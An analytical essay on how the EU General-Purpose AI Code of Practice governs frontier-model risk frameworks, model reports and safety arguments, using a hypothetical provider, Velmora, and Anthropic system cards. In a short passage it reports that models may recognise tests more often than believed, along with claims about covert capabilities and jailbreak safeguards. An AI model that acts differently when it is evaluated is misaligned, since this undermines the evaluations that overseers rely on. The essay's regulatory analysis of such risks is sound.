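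The new model counts as similarly safe or safer with regard to a risk if three conditions hold. First, the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. Third, the provider knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the model materially more dangerous. The provider must leave a margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its Model Report.

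A model that qualifies doesn't need external evaluations for that risk, and the provider doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. These exemptions give the provider a reason to overstate how similar a new model is to the reference model. Suppose Velmora's first model scores 40% on a quick hacking benchmark and the next scores 42%. Velmora dismisses the two points as minor, then uses the second model as the reference for a third. After five such steps the score is 50%, and no outside evaluator has tested any model since the first. Appendix 2 doesn't clearly prevent this. Velmora could avoid the problem by comparing each new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

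Lightweight benchmarks may also miss the differences that matter most. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi writes that Opus 5 matched Anthropic's larger models on many practical tasks but, unlike Mythos 5, could not string together many exploits on the fly. If Mythos 5 had been the newer model, short tasks might have made it look no more dangerous than Opus 5. thezvi also complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are "fully saturated", meaning that models already score about as high as the tests allow. Two models with perfect scores would meet the benchmark condition even if one were far more capable, though a provider would struggle to defend such a test as state-of-the-art.

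Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses similar reasoning. It argues that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the provider has six months under Appendix 2 to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. The provider may have to act sooner under Measure 4.2 if the newer model's own risk is no longer acceptable.

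### Testing the public case for Claude Opus 5.5

Providers have largely not published their Model Reports. Measure 10.2 requires a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and no company appears to have published one under that name. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code, but this outline is not a justification for releasing a particular model.

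The closest public substitute is a system card, a document in which a company describes a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is a useful example because Anthropic tested the model's risks under both its scaling policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. Companies write system cards for the public, so the AI Office may have details that the cards leave out.

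Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so it relies on the model's limited capabilities for CB-2 and on safeguards for CB-1. It has given the model the same expanded biological protections as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because of its weaknesses. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on "several" of those weaknesses. Anthropic concludes that they limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts.

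This is the kind of justification that Measure 7.2 requires, and a biologist could challenge it. However, the word "several" needs explaining. Several weaknesses are more than enough to rule out CB-2 if each was sufficient alone, but if only the combination ruled it out, the AI Office would need to know which ones Opus 5.5 had overcome.

The conclusion also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on an earlier system card, thezvi objects that Anthropic narrowed the threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people make such weapons, and now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. He is right that the new test is harder to meet. A model might save a team of trained virologists months of work without being able to replace any of them. Such a model could have crossed the old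 threshold but would stay below the new one, so if Anthropic relied on the new wording in a Model Report, it would have to explain why that help was acceptable.

On cyber offence, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every evaluation in the card. When Anthropic tested it as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. The release therefore depends heavily on safeguards outside the model, such as the filters and the rerouting to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way of tricking the model into giving seriously dangerous help.

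Anthropic also chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms. Filters with a wide margin block more requests that only resemble an attack, including some from legitimate security staff. Measure 7.2 requires details of the margin, so a Model Report should explain how much wider it is and what would justify narrowing it. The card's summary of chemical and biological risk mentions no margin for the CB-2 judgement. A margin would be at least as useful there, because the model is supposed to be below the CB-2 threshold.

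The conditions that would void the justification are mostly implicit. Anthropic's case would weaken if users found a critical jailbreak, or if better prompting overcame the weaknesses that keep the model below CB-2. A Model Report must list these conditions because they help determine when the provider has to update the report.

For alignment risk, the card refers readers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which breaks its argument into numbered claims, making it easy for a critic to dispute one step at a time. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

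The limitations listed in the Risk Report are less useful as conditions. One is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. That would be a good reason for doubt, but Anthropic would need to say how often models would have to recognize tests to change its conclusion. The Code lets a provider refer to information it has already given the AI Office, so a Model Report could rely on the August claims too, if they also hold for the model released in September.

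Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. The card adds that external testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model is far from replacing its researchers. Measure 7.2 also calls for an account of whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed. Such an account might describe a safeguard that Anthropic added because of their findings, or a result that would have led it to postpone the release.

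## Whether the filings amount to a conditional safety argument

Velmora's Framework of March 2027 and its Model Report of September could together form one argument. The Framework states the conditions a Tier 2 model must meet before the company may sell it, and the report explains why this particular model meets them. A provider that signs the Code commits to a conditional safety argument if the Code requires both parts. If the Code requires the provider to give its reasons only in the report, the provider can put off choosing them until it knows which ones it needs.

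### Which parts the Code requires, and when

In the frozen lake example, the village starts in November by writing down a condition (thick ice), a response (a daily patrol) and a reason why that is enough. It adds evidence and a conclusion in January. It should also list defeaters, which are facts that would overturn the conclusion, such as a week of warm weather.

A provider's filings have the same parts:

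| Part | Where the Code requires it | When the provider writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: the model is in a given tier | Measure 4.1, point (1) | In advance, in the Framework |
| Response: the safeguards for that tier | Measure 1.1, point (2)(b) | In advance, as a "high-level description" |
| Reason: why following the rule keeps the risk acceptable | Measure 4.1, point (3) | In advance, in the Framework |
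| Evidence: test results and details of the safeguards | Measure 7.3 | At release, in the Model Report |
| Conclusion: why this model's risks are acceptable | Measure 7.2, point (1) | At release, as a "detailed justification" |
| Defeaters: when the justification would no longer hold | Measure 7.2, point (2) | At release, in the Model Report |

"In advance" means before the release. For Velmora's first model, it also meant before the full evaluations, though a provider can revise its Framework later.

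Every part of the argument has a place in the table, but the response and the reason are not firmly connected. Measure 1.1 requires a provider to justify its acceptance criteria and forecasts, but only to describe the safeguards at each tier. Point (3) of Measure 4.1 requires the provider to justify how "the use of these tiers" ensures that the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't mention the safeguards.

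A provider can write its acceptance rule in two ways. If the rule is "a Tier 2 model is acceptable once we vet customers", the provider has to explain why vetting works to justify it. If the rule is "we release a Tier 2 model only if we estimate at most one major attack in 50 years", the provider can justify that figure in its Framework and leave open whether vetting will achieve it.

The measures also omit some parts of a careful safety argument. They require tiers to be measurable but do not require a pass mark for the safeguards. Velmora chose to set one: its testers must try for 300 hours to get past the access limit and fail. Without that number, it could have tested for 40 hours in August and called the result sufficient.

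A provider also does not have to show which piece of evidence supports which claim. It could submit a Model Report with hundreds of pages of results and a long justification, and leave the AI Office to connect them. External evaluators test the model, but no measure requires anyone outside the company to check whether the argument is coherent.

### Velmora's two branches

In March, Velmora doesn't know which tier its model will reach, so it prepares an argument from inability and an argument from safeguards:

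| Part | Below Tier 2: the model can't do it | At Tier 2: the safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (March) | The model solves at most 4 of the 50 day-long tasks | The model solves 5 or more, but never completes the network attack |
| Response (March) | Refusal training and monitoring | Vetted customers, 300 hours of failed attempts to get past the access limit, security against organised criminals |
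| Reason (March) | A criminal group would still need a specialist it can't recruit | Vetting keeps out at least 18 of the 20 groups, and they have no other way in |
| Evidence (September) | Scores with the safeguards off, and signs that testers drew out the model's full ability | Results of the false applications, the testers' records, the security review |
| Defeaters (September) | Someone gets a much higher score with better tools | Groups apply repeatedly, or someone steals the model |

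The limit is four tasks because of Velmora's safety margin. The model solved six, so Velmora completes only the argument from safeguards.

The argument from inability is harder to make than it looks. Velmora tolerates one major attack every 50 years, or 0.02 a year. Divided among 20 criminal groups, that is a 0.1% chance per group per year, but Velmora estimates 1% for an unprotected Tier 2 model. Taken literally, the Framework implies that the risk rises tenfold when a model solves a fifth task.

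No change that dramatic happens between four tasks and five. Velmora should instead argue that it set the line low enough that a model just below it can't replace a specialist, and that the danger starts somewhere above the line. It would need evidence for this too, perhaps from an exercise in which security experts watch amateurs attempt a break-in with a weaker model.

A defeater also does more damage to the argument from safeguards than to the argument from inability. If outside users get a Tier 1 model to solve ten of the tasks, the argument from inability fails, but Velmora can switch to the argument from safeguards if it has those safeguards ready. If someone steals a Tier 2 model, Velmora has no argument to switch to, because its Tier 3 rule is not to sell the model, and that has no effect on a stolen copy.

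The Code clearly requires Velmora's Framework to contain both conditions and an outline of both responses. It is less clear how much of the reasoning about vetting had to be there in March. Velmora could have written any of these sentences:

> "Vetting will keep out at least 18 of the 20 criminal groups, which limits major attacks on hospitals to one in 50 years."
>
> "We will sell a Tier 2 model only to vetted customers, and only if we then estimate at most one major attack on a hospital in 50 years."
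>
> "We will apply appropriate access controls to models with significant cyber capabilities."

The sentence about 18 groups contains an argument, the one about estimating attacks contains a decision rule, and the one about "appropriate access controls" contains neither. Each sentence corresponds to a different reading of the Code.

### Reading the Code as requiring the argument

The case for requiring the full argument begins with the word "ensures". A provider has to justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and a rule can ensure this only if the response it calls for works. Proving that a restaurant's cooks always follow a rule to heat chicken to 40°C doesn't show that the rule is adequate, because that temperature doesn't kill the bacteria. By the same logic, Velmora has to show that vetting keeps criminals out.

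The chapter's stated purpose is also a reason for providers to defend the rules in their Frameworks. Samwald and colleagues describe the Framework as outlining the processes that providers use "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from their models are acceptable", and it would serve that purpose badly if nobody had defended its rules.

On this view, a provider that has written down its conditions, responses, reasons, evidence and defeaters has produced most of a safety case, even though the commitments and measures never use that term.

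However, a rule can ensure that risk is acceptable without predicting that any safeguard will work. Suppose Velmora sells a Tier 2 model only when it estimates at most one attack in 50 years. If vetting fails, Velmora cancels the launch, and hospitals are still safe provided the estimate is right. Velmora could therefore meet point (3) by defending the limit and how it makes the estimate. The "high-level description" of safeguards fits this reading better, since nobody could use an outline of how vetting works to show that it will exclude 18 groups.

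### Reading the Code as requiring a rule, then an argument

The Code demands more detail in the Model Report than in the Framework. The Framework needs a "high-level description" of the provider's processes and safeguards, while the Model Report needs a "detailed justification" for accepting the risk. This difference suggests that the drafters deliberately left the detailed argument until release. On this reading, Velmora had to give the AI Office a rule in March but did not have to argue that the risk was acceptable until September.

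This order is practical because Velmora had no vetting team in March 2027, so any claim then about how many criminals the team would catch was a guess. By late August, Velmora could hire people to submit 100 false applications and count how many the team approved. An argument based on that count is better than one written five months earlier, and the rule still stops Velmora from choosing a more convenient limit after seeing the count.

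This reading explains the argument from safeguards well, but it doesn't fit the argument from inability. The risk from a model below Tier 2 is acceptable because such a model can't replace a specialist. Velmora drew the line there for the same reason. A provider has to justify its tiers in the Framework, so by September Velmora would have had little to add except the score and evidence that the testing was thorough.

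The Code therefore requires nearly all of the argument from inability to be set out in advance, but only a rule and an outline of the safeguards for the argument from safeguards. The argument from safeguards is becoming the more important of the two, because the argument from inability is ceasing to hold for the most capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Reading the Code as too vague to require either

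A sceptic would reply that no measure sets a minimum amount of detail for the Framework. Samwald and colleagues allow risk estimates as short as one word, and OpenAI's published tiers depend on terms such as "substantial". Small and medium-sized companies may also reduce the detail in their Model Reports to match their capacity. An argument is of little use to a regulator if the provider can word each step so that no result could contradict it.

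The Code's definitions make this worse, because the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. "Appropriate access controls" therefore means access controls that are suitable and necessary to mitigate the risk. Velmora would have promised to do whatever turned out to be necessary, without saying what that was.

But a Framework made up of such sentences would breach the Code. "Significant cyber capabilities" is not a measurable tier, so it fails point (1) of Measure 4.1. The sentence also fails point (2), because it doesn't explain how Velmora would decide whether the risk was acceptable. "High-level" applies to the processes and safeguards, but the Framework must both describe and justify the criteria.

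The sceptic's case is even weaker for the Model Report, which must contain every relevant test result and a detailed justification. The chapter's preamble also ties the detail of documentation to the level of risk, so a provider must explain more for a Tier 2 model than for a Tier 1 model.

The sceptic is right about the safeguards for each tier. "Appropriate access controls" might pass as a high-level description of them, which would leave the argument from safeguards with almost no written basis. The AI Office could still object to the rule as a whole under point (3), but a provider with a good rule and a vague list of safeguards would have a decent defence.

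### What the drafts required

Earlier versions of the Code called for more of the argument in advance. The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). That draft already had two linked documents, the Framework and the reports. The Framework set the guidelines for the reports, and lessons from the reports fed back into the Framework (The Decoder, *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*).

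Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) lists "if-then" requirements among the tools the Code might use. In its example, if a model has capability X, signatories commit to putting in place mitigations Y, tracked by performance indicators Z. This commitment has almost exactly the form of a conditional safety argument.

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) omits the sentence. It also omits the performance indicators, which the drafters had come to see as easy to game. One indicator had set a target that 100% of risk tiers have either a description of mitigations or a statement that none yet existed. A provider could have met that target by describing a useless safeguard for every tier.

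The final Code still contains conditionals, since a provider has to say which safeguards it would need at each tier. But dropping the sentence removed the suggestion that the Code itself might link particular capabilities to particular safeguards, and the provider now specifies both.

The main changes to the argument were these:

| Subject | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
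| A tier of unacceptable risk | For every identified risk | For each selected type of risk | Not required; at least one tier the model hasn't reached |
| Deciding in advance | "Pre-defined" tiers, and a Framework before the final training run | "Pre-defined" criteria, and a Framework within four weeks of notification | Deadlines based on notification and release; "pre-defined" removed |
| Detail on safeguards | As much as the science allows | The greatest possible given the science | "High-level description" |
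| Why the safeguards are enough | For unacceptable tiers, the Framework justifies why the provider expects them to be | The Framework describes how the provider will assess whether they are | The Framework justifies how using the criteria ensures acceptable risk |
| When the safeguards might fail | In the Framework | In the Framework | In the Model Report |
| Reasons for releasing the model | "Clear chain of reasoning" | "Clear chain of reasoning" | "Detailed justification" |

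The best evidence of what Velmora owed in March 2027 is how the drafts changed the duty to explain why safeguards are enough. The second draft would have required something like the sentence about keeping out 18 groups, at least for any tier Velmora considered unacceptable without safeguards. Under the third draft, a plan to test vetting with false applications might have been enough. The final text doesn't expressly require either. The drafters wrote the stronger duty and then removed it, which supports the view that the argument from safeguards can wait until release.

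The drafters asked for less explanation of the safeguards in advance, but they made other requirements stricter. The final text adds a duty to justify how the criteria "ensure" acceptable risk, and this duty covers every risk and every tier. It also tightens the rule for deciding whether to proceed. Under the March 2025 draft, signatories would have used their criteria "to inform the decision", but now they may proceed only if they have determined that the risk is acceptable.

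### The missing tier of unacceptable risk

Dropping the unacceptable tier follows partly from a change in how providers define tiers, so it is less of a retreat than it looks. The third draft let them define tiers by expected harm or harmful outcomes, and a sufficiently bad outcome is unacceptable by definition. The final Code requires them to define tiers by capabilities, which don't by themselves determine whether a risk is acceptable. A model that can break into hospital networks might pose an acceptable risk on an isolated computer and an unacceptable one on a public website.

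The third draft included a useful example that was later dropped. It described a cyber tier for models that can fully automate attacks on the scale of those by a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Before a model reached that tier, the provider would need security at the fourth level of RAND's scale. According to the example, such mitigations "do not yet exist" and are still a subject of research.

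Both drafts required providers to make the same admission in their Frameworks where it applied. The third draft also required them to describe when they would stop developing or selling a model for lack of adequate safeguards, and how they would fall back on another model. For most of this, the final Code relies on the general rule that a provider may not proceed with an unacceptable risk.

The difference matters for Velmora at Tier 3, where its Framework requires security that can keep out a foreign intelligence service. Velmora may not be able to build this. The third draft would have required it to say so where appropriate, but the Code lets it list the security it "would need" without mentioning that nobody knows how to provide it. If a conditional argument relies on an impossible response, it is an argument for stopping, so the AI Office should ask which of Velmora's responses are possible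 today.

### How much weight the drafts can bear

The drafts can help us choose between interpretations that the final wording allows, but they can't add a duty that it lacks. The drafters warned in December 2024 that an unchanged passage might be one they had not yet had time to address. They added notes to both later drafts explaining their changes. The final chapter has no such notes beside its measures, so the reasons for the last round of cuts are partly guesswork.

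The drafters did explain one earlier cut. The first draft required the report to match what the company used internally to make its decision. Some respondents objected that this was burdensome and might lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The drafters removed the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind the decision instead.

Their concern was reasonable, since a company that fears its memos could be used against it will write fewer of them. But the change also made it easier to write the argument after the decision. Suppose Velmora's chief risk officer had approved the September launch because a large customer was threatening to leave, and a colleague had then written the calculation about vetting. The calculation might be correct, and the Model Report might look the same. But Velmora would still have to describe how it made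 the decision, and that description would be misleading if it left out the customer's threat.

Commentary on the Code can also mislead readers when it is based on an old draft. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* welcomed Measure II.1.2 for making release decisions more transparent, but that measure is from the third draft and contained the unacceptable tier that the final Code lacks. METR also published a sample Framework based on the third draft before the current one.

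Both were accurate about the version they used, but a reader who relied on either for the final text would overestimate what a provider must write in advance. Roman numerals in measure numbers, references to performance indicators, and the phrases "unacceptable systemic risk tier" and "clear chain of reasoning" are signs that a commentator is working from a draft. Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs, runs a website with the final text and explanations by the drafters, but he tells readers to rely on the official documents if the site differs from them.

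### What a safety case would add

The second draft's phrase "clear chain of reasoning" came closer to describing a safety case than "detailed justification", which replaced it. The chain was meant to connect the evidence in the report to the provider's claims about safety. A detailed justification need not do this. Velmora could describe its vetting procedure over 40 pages, including the forms customers fill in, without explaining what its approval of 3 of 100 false applications implies about safety.

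A safety case would have to make that step explicit. It would include the claim that vetting keeps out enough criminal groups, the false applications as evidence, and the assumption that real criminals are no better at deceiving the vetting team than the people Velmora hired. A critic could then challenge that assumption, which is probably the weakest part of the argument because criminals can buy stolen identities, while Velmora's testers had to invent theirs.

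Safety cases can also come earlier than a Model Report. OpenAI's new processes include a safety case and a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Under the Code, a provider doesn't have to send the AI Office a written justification until the model goes on the market.

Before then, the Code requires Velmora to keep track of key decisions, such as letting its engineers use the new model in the summer of 2027, and to give the AI Office information about them on request. If the Office asked in July, it could learn what Velmora had decided and how, but the detailed justification for the model would not be due until September.

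## The legal force of a provider's own criteria

Velmora's Framework allows a Tier 2 model to go on sale only after hired testers have tried for 300 hours to get past the access limit and failed. Suppose that, with customers waiting for the September launch, Velmora had stopped the tests after 200 hours and released the model.

Velmora has broken the 300-hour rule it wrote for itself, but that does not necessarily mean it has broken the law. It chose to sign the Code. Article 55(1) of the AI Act would bind Velmora even if it had not signed, but that article does not mention Frameworks or tiers.

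### From a broken rule to an infringement

The argument from the missing 100 hours to a fine has four steps:

1. Velmora departed from its Framework.
2. The departure breached the Code.
3. Velmora failed to assess or mitigate systemic risk as Article 55(1) requires.
4. Velmora acted intentionally or negligently.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a fine of this kind requires only an infringement of the Act and fault. A provider's departure from its own criteria and its breach of the Code matter because they help to prove both.

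The departure is easy to prove because 300 is an exact figure, but whether it breached the Code is a question of interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a method for such questions. It interprets Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for risk, from the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have a practical effect.

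The same method works for acceptance criteria. Signatories promise in Measure 1.2 to "implement the processes and measures outlined in their Framework", and the ordinary meaning of those words covers the 300 hours. Velmora could point out that the sentence continues "as specified in the following paragraphs", and that those paragraphs describe the four-step cycle and monitoring, not particular safeguards. But the glossary defines acceptance criteria as those that signatories "use to decide" whether a risk is acceptable, and Velmora ignored its criterion instead of using it. Requiring providers to write and justify criteria would also have little point if they could ignore them.

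If a power cut had stopped the testers at 298 hours, treating such a small lapse as a breach would be disproportionate. The Code asks providers to record each departure and the reason for it, so some departures were evidently expected. But the AI Office should be able to show that stopping at 200 hours to meet a launch date breached the Code.

The argument is most likely to fail at the step from the Code to Article 55(1), because nothing in the Act obliges a provider to follow its own Framework. Velmora could say that 300 hours was more than the law required, or that a week of automated attacks on the access limit made up for the missing hours. Samwald and colleagues give this some support in the chapter's preamble, where they write that innovations should count as advancing the state of the art if providers can show equal or better safety through more efficient means.

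Still, Velmora's own rule is good evidence against the provider. Suppose a builder writes in his plans that a balcony needs eight bolts, then fits five. The law requires only that the balcony be safe, and eight may have been more than it needed. But the builder thought eight were necessary before he was in a hurry, so he has to explain why five are enough.

The rule also helps to prove fault. Velmora can hardly claim it didn't know more testing was needed when it had explained in its Framework why 300 hours were necessary.

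Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can urgently block a model before opening proceedings, but only if it finds at first sight that the provider infringed the Act. A provider's failure to follow its Framework would not be enough by itself.

### Why signing the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Under Article 55(2) of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Only compliance with such a standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity", and only for the duties that the standard covers. Some papers on the Code mistakenly state that signatories enjoy this presumption.

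These two rules are next to each other in the same paragraph, which may explain the confusion. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act, has since stated in recital 41 that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

Velmora can only rely on the Code, so its Framework and Model Report are evidence, and the AI Office decides how much weight to give them. Objective A of the Code likewise states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If Velmora had a presumption in its favour, the Office would have to treat it as compliant until the Office proved otherwise.

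A good reason to treat codes and standards differently is that a standards body writes a standard for everyone, whereas each provider writes its own acceptance criteria under the Code. If adherence to the Code gave a presumption of conformity, Velmora could set its own criteria, meet them, and leave the Office to prove that they were too lax.

The Code contains one presumption of its own. If a provider divides responsibility for risk among its managers in a way that Measure 8.1 describes, the Office presumes that the provider has fulfilled that Measure, but not that it complies with the Act. Measure 4.1 has no equivalent, so a provider can't copy a ready-made set of tiers and expect the Office to accept it.

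### The power to give the Code general validity

Until July 2026, the Commission could have given the Code a wider effect. The original Article 56(6) allowed it to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union" (SpringLex, 2024). The Act didn't define that phrase, which could have meant that every provider, whether or not it had signed, had to use the Code to demonstrate compliance.

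The Commission does not appear to have used this power for the Code. The Code's status rests instead on an assessment by the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states. They found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025.

The Digital Omnibus removed the power to approve codes by implementing act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council explain that the codes' effect is too limited to need such an act.

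In the recital, Parliament and the Council also now make clear that providers can rely on a code "assessed as adequate". Article 55(2) refers to an "approved" code, and the only step that Article 56(6) called approval was the implementing act. A critic could therefore have argued that the Code was never approved and that nobody could rely on it. The recital cites Article 54(2), apparently meaning Article 55(2), since Article 54 concerns providers' representatives in the EU.

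General validity would have extended the Code's Measures to other companies. Under those Measures each provider chooses its own numbers, so Velmora's 300 hours would not have become a rule for the others.

### What the AI Office would have to prove in four cases

The Office's task depends on what the provider wrote and whether it followed it:

| Provider | What the AI Office would have to prove | Best evidence | Likely defence |
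|---|---|---|---|
| **A signatory breaks a strict criterion.** Velmora stops after 200 of 300 hours. | 200 hours were not enough to assess or mitigate the risk | Velmora's reasons for requiring 300 | The rule went further than the law |
| **A signatory meets a lax criterion.** Velmora's Framework requires only a warning in the terms of use, and Velmora publishes one. | The criterion itself was inadequate | Stricter practice elsewhere and research on safeguards | Velmora followed a Framework that the Office had seen |
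| **A signatory weakens a criterion before release.** Velmora accepts the manager's proposal in May and sells the model as Tier 1. | The new criterion was inadequate | The old version, its justification and the date of the change | Velmora followed the Framework in force |
| **A non-signatory has no tiers.** A rival releases a similar model. | The rival did not adequately assess or mitigate the risk by any means | The rival's failure to explain its decision | Article 55 doesn't require tiers |

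If Velmora breaks its strict criterion, the Office doesn't have to prove that 300 hours was the right amount of testing. It could have testers complete the missing 100 hours. If one of them gets past the limit at hour 250, the Office has a strong case. If nobody does, Velmora will say that its mitigation was adequate. But Article 55(1) requires providers to assess risks as well as mitigate them, and Velmora released the model without knowing whether the limit would hold. The Office could argue that the later test result doesn't make up for failing to complete the assessment before release.

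If Velmora meets a lax criterion, the Office can't accuse it of contradicting itself. The example in the table is extreme. A warning stops few criminals, so the Office could use Velmora's own estimate that an unprotected Tier 2 model would lead to one major attack every five years. A moderately lax criterion would be harder to challenge. If Velmora had promised 100 hours of testing and delivered them, the Office would have to show why 100 was too few, probably with its own experts.

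Velmora might add that the Office had held its Framework since April and never objected. This is a weak defence against the infringement, because the Office doesn't approve Frameworks and EU courts generally protect a company's expectations only when an authority has given it precise assurances. The Office's failure to object might help Velmora argue that it wasn't negligent.

Weakening a criterion before release does not in itself infringe Article 55, since the Act does not oblige a provider to keep an earlier version of its Framework. The Office would have to show that the new criterion was inadequate, just as it would if the criterion had always been lax. But the Office could also cite Velmora's earlier argument for a margin for chance, and Velmora would have to explain what it had learned since March, apart from the score, to justify the change.

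A misleading reason in the changelog would breach Measure 1.3 and damage Velmora's credibility, but the Office would still have to connect the change to a failure to assess or mitigate the risk.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code and doesn't use risk tiers hasn't broken any promise. However, Article 55(2) requires a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard to demonstrate adequate alternative means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. The provider could do this without tiers, for example by showing that it commissions an outside safety review of each model and follows the result. If it can't explain how it tells an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one, the AI Office could argue that it hasn't assessed the risk at all. The Office might also treat the failure to demonstrate compliance as a separate infringement of Article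 55(2), though the paragraph sets no deadline or format for the demonstration.

Velmora could be in a similar position to its rival. Article 55(2) refers to providers that do not "adhere" to a code, not to those that haven't signed one. A signatory that ignores its Framework on cyber offence may therefore have to show by other means that it has dealt with that risk.

### The incentive to write weak criteria

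The AI Office has the easiest case against a provider that wrote a strict, exact rule and failed to meet it. This is uncomfortable for a regulator, and a company lawyer would notice it when reviewing a draft Framework.

Suppose Velmora plans to do about 300 hours of testing regardless of what its Framework promises, but knows that a tester might resign halfway through. It estimates a 30% chance of completing fewer than 300 hours and a 2% chance of completing fewer than 100. Promising 100 hours instead of 300 makes it 15 times less likely to break its Framework, without reducing the testing it plans. The lower promise also gives Velmora less reason to replace a tester who resigns after 150 hours.

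The Commission has announced that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Adhering to the Code includes justifying how the criteria ensure acceptable risk, so officials have to examine the criteria themselves. If they checked only whether each company had followed its own Framework, the company with the weakest Framework would find it easiest to pass.

A weak criterion also hurts the provider. Velmora relies on its Framework to demonstrate compliance, and a promise of 100 hours is weaker evidence than a promise of 300. If criminals later get past the access limit, Velmora will want to show that it took the danger seriously.

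### How far "appropriate" and "state of the art" limit weak criteria

The Code's glossary gives the AI Office a standard for judging lax criteria. Tiers and safety mitigations must be "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary, and achieved through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk at a given time. The state of the art goes beyond best practice and means the forefront of research, governance and technology.

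The Framework as a whole must be state-of-the-art. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a provider that tests its access limits for 100 hours will struggle to defend that figure if five rivals test theirs for 300. If a provider relies on a best practice or state-of-the-art measure to show that it adheres to the Code, it must keep a record of why it chose that measure and give the record to the AI Office on request.

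Best practice is a weaker constraint than the state of the art, because it depends on what providers accept. If the five rivals all cut their tests to 100 hours, 100 hours could become best practice. The state of the art is harder for providers to lower together, since it includes research. If academics showed that testers usually break such limits after about 250 hours, a 100-hour test would look outdated even if every provider used it.

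A larger gap in the glossary is that its definitions cover processes, measures and methods, but not how much harm a provider may tolerate. Velmora could use the best available method to estimate how often attacks on hospitals would occur, then decide to tolerate one every five years instead of one every 50. Research can improve the estimate, but it can't settle how many attacks are acceptable. The Office can therefore use the glossary more effectively against weak safeguards than against a high tolerance for risk.

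For the tolerance itself, the Office would have to rely on the chapter's purpose. In recital (i), signatories accept that purposive interpretation is "particularly important" for keeping the chapter effective. This helps when a passage has two plausible readings, and a reading that allows frequent attacks on hospitals would be hard to reconcile with a duty to mitigate systemic risk. But the purpose doesn't set a numerical limit on tolerable harm. An authority can also punish a company only if the company could foresee that the law forbade its conduct, so the Office would have a stronger case if it had first published guidance on tolerable levels of harm.

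These arguments can be used mainly against signatories. Article 55(1) requires every provider's evaluations to reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't apply that standard to the provider's acceptance criteria.

### Making a provider's commitment binding

During a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, a provider can offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can then make those commitments legally binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

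For example, the Office might raise the missing 100 hours with Velmora. Velmora could then offer to complete them and to run a 300-hour test before every later Tier 2 release. If the Commission accepts, the 300-hour rule no longer depends on Velmora's Framework, so Velmora can't remove it by issuing a new version of the Framework with a changelog.

This power depends on the provider making an offer, which it may see no reason to do unless it fears something worse. The alternative is a request from the Commission under paragraph 1, but the provision on complying with the Act covers only Articles 53 and 54, not Article 55, which is the relevant article here. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, where necessary and appropriate.

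Paragraph 3 also covers only commitments to "implement mitigation measures". A longer test of the access limit probably qualifies, since it is part of making the safeguard work. A promise to freeze the acceptance criteria during testing less clearly qualifies, because it concerns how Velmora judges a risk. The Code's glossary counts the duties on Frameworks as "governance mitigations", which would help the Commission argue that the promise qualifies, but a glossary in a voluntary code doesn't define terms in the Act.

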